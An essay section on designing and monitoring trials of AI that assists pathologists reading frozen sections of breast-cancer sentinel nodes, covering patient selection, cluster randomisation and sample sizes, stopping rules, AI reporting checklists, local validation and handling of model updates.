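A trial of AI for reading sentinel nodes should leave out most women with early breast cancer, because the result would rarely change their operation. Treeratanapun, Lerttiendamrong and colleagues reached that conclusion for patients who met the Z0011 criteria in *Omission of intraoperative frozen section in sentinel lymph node biopsy*, and the review *Evolving Landscape of Intraoperative Evaluation of Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy* reached it for the smallest tumour deposits. The trial should instead enrol women who have had chemotherapy before surgery, at hospitals where a positive sentinel node still leads to a dissection.

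A trial in Izmir, Turkey, shows how easily researchers can enrol the wrong patients. The trial, which doesn't involve AI, randomises 142 women to have their sentinel nodes examined by frozen section or by permanent section alone (Syfrah, 2026). Testing frozen section itself is a good idea, but the investigators exclude women who have had chemotherapy and women who can't have radiotherapy, the two groups in whom the answer is most likely to matter. The trial's entry lists the number of women randomised as the main outcome, which doesn't measure whether frozen sections help. The only other outcome is the share of women in the permanent-section group who need a dissection, with no matching figure for the frozen-section group.

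Again, only the pathologist would see the output in the AI trial. Surgeons would not remove nodes based on a score, and a second pathologist would have to confirm any deposit that the first noticed only because the model had marked it. The control group would have ordinary frozen sections. Both groups would have the same thorough permanent sections with antibody stains, because a laboratory that examines one group more closely will find more missed deposits in that group.

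This trial should randomise hospitals instead of patients. The model's main contribution is to draw attention to tiny deposits, and a pathologist who has seen it do so for months may search differently in every node. But patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The number of patients has to rise by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how alike patients in the same hospital are. With 50 patients per hospital and ρ at 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial would need nearly twice as many patients.

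In the Indian study by Mishra and colleagues, frozen section missed a positive node in 7 of 109 women (6.4%). If each miss led to a second operation and the model halved the number of misses, a trial that randomised patients would need about 930 in each group. A trial that randomised hospitals would need about 1,850 patients in each group, or 74 hospitals in all. Fewer hospitals would be needed if they all started without the model and each switched to it on a randomly chosen date. This design would also prevent habits learned with the model from affecting the comparison period.

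The trial would count second operations on the armpit and needless dissections, meaning dissections done after a frozen section was wrongly reported as showing cancer. A panel should review the frozen slide before calling a dissection needless, because the frozen section may have used up a tiny deposit of cancer. Investigators should measure arm swelling and shoulder movement after two years and recurrence after five.

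The trial should also have its strictest stopping rule for needless dissections. If 0.5% of women with clear nodes have one, about two cases would be expected among the first 400 such women. The committee could pause the trial if a sixth case occurs in that group. The chance of reaching six is less than 2% if the true rate is 0.5%, and about 80% if the true rate is 2%.

### What researchers should report

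Different reporting checklists apply at different stages. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, researchers using it should report where their data came from, how they labelled and processed the images, and how the model performed on outside data. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in live care, with an emphasis on workflow and human factors, as *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* explains. For a frozen-section model, such a study might follow 50 operations and record how long each scan took, how many scans failed, when the pathologist changed a diagnosis and what the surgeon then did. No published frozen-section study covers this stage properly, and one would be cheap to run.

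CONSORT-AI covers reports of randomised trials, and its companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial protocols. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the ordinary checklist for reports, and SPIRIT-AI adds 15 to the one for protocols. These items include the version of the algorithm, how inputs are handled, how people and the AI interact, and an analysis of errors. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* calls both guidelines essential once AI directly influences the choice of surgery.

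These requirements would have filled some gaps in published papers. *TRIAGE* says that papers on diagnostic AI often omit how the researchers chose the cut-off. The account of CRISP's sorting scheme leaves out both how the researchers chose the cut-off and how many errors the scheme made.

But following a checklist can't fix a study that measures the wrong outcome. The investigators in Izmir could report every item accurately and still not learn whether frozen sections help. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* also notes that STARD-AI is long enough to put people off and may not keep up with changes in the technology.

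### Checking the model at each hospital

A hospital should still test the model on its own slides after a good trial elsewhere, because BRAVE's error rate varied so much between hospitals.

A hospital can first test the model without new patients by scanning recent frozen sections whose final diagnoses it already has, then running the model on them with the cut-off it intends to use. If the model finds 190 of 200 cancers, its sensitivity is probably between 91% and 97%. If it raises no false alarms in 300 clear cases, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. The hospital should use consecutive cases and include poor-quality slides, because handpicked slides would make the model look better than it is.

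The second check is a silent run of a few weeks, in which the model reads slides during real operations and nobody sees the output. This reveals problems that tests on stored slides can't, such as whether the network can handle the load on a busy morning and how many slides the scanner rejects. A rejected slide should count as a case without an answer.

After that, any change in the laboratory can alter what the model receives. The right test depends on the change:

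- After a change of scanner, staff can rescan a fixed set of slides and compare the scores.
- A new stain is harder to test, because staff can't restain old slides in the same way. They have to cut neighbouring slices from leftover tissue and stain one by each method.
- For a software update, the old and new versions can read the same scans.

Unlike most uses of medical AI, frozen-section diagnosis can be checked against the right answer within days for nearly every patient, using the permanent section. A hospital can therefore keep a running count of the model's misses, but a drop in sensitivity takes time to detect because there are few positive cases. If a hospital has 75 positive cases every three months and the model's sensitivity drops from 95% to 85%, expected misses per quarter rise from about 4 to about 11. An alarm set at eight misses would go off in 89% of quarters at the lower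 sensitivity, and falsely in about 3% of quarters at the higher one. By then, the model would already have missed seven or eight more cancers than expected at 95% sensitivity. The share of slides that the model flags gives an earlier warning, because every slide counts toward it and no one has to wait for a final diagnosis.

### Are outcome trials too slow?

Developers can reasonably object that a model will be out of date before a trial of it ends. A surgical trial can take more than seven years, and no developer will or should leave a model unchanged for that long. In one Chinese lung trial, surgeons remove less than a lobe when the frozen section shows a very early cancer. Tundra Space's *Sublobar Resection for Adenocarcinoma in Situ/Minimally Invasive Adenocarcinoma* gives the trial's dates as March 2023 to December 2030, for only 390 patients. The main outcome is survival without recurrence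 at five years, according to MedPath.

A trial could report needless dissections and reoperations first and leave recurrence, which takes longest to appear, to long-term follow-up. The permanent section shows within days whether a dissection was needless, and most reoperations are known within six months. Recruiting enough patients need not take years either, since the 33,000-participant study in Guangzhou was due to finish within eight months of starting.

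A trial doesn't have to use the same version of a model throughout. Perimeter tested a developmental version of Claire's software in the first part of its trial, updated it under a plan written beforehand, and tested the final version in the second part. The main result therefore excluded the 165 women in the first part.

The FDA has also given Perimeter advance approval to retrain the software without another trial. Each new version must be no worse than the approved one in AUC, sensitivity and specificity on images the company has reserved for this test. Comparing every version with the approved one is important because if each only had to come within two points of the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without any of them failing the test.

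Comparing a new version with the old one on stored images works best for small changes. The new version might match the old one on those images but show its results differently, or be right so often that pathologists stop checking it. The Claire trial shows how far surgeons' decisions can depart from the software's output. A change to what the pathologist sees should therefore require at least a new reader study, and a change to who acts on the output should require a new trial.

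The objection is stronger when a trial finds no benefit. A more accurate model used in the same way will probably reduce reoperations if an older one did. But it might also succeed where the older one failed, so hospitals could reject a useful tool because of a result that no longer applies. A better model would fix the problem only if the trial failed because the older model was wrong, rather than because pathologists ignored it or the right answer made no difference to the patient. Researchers could distinguish these causes if the trial recorded the pathologist's first reading, the model's output and the surgeon's action in every case.
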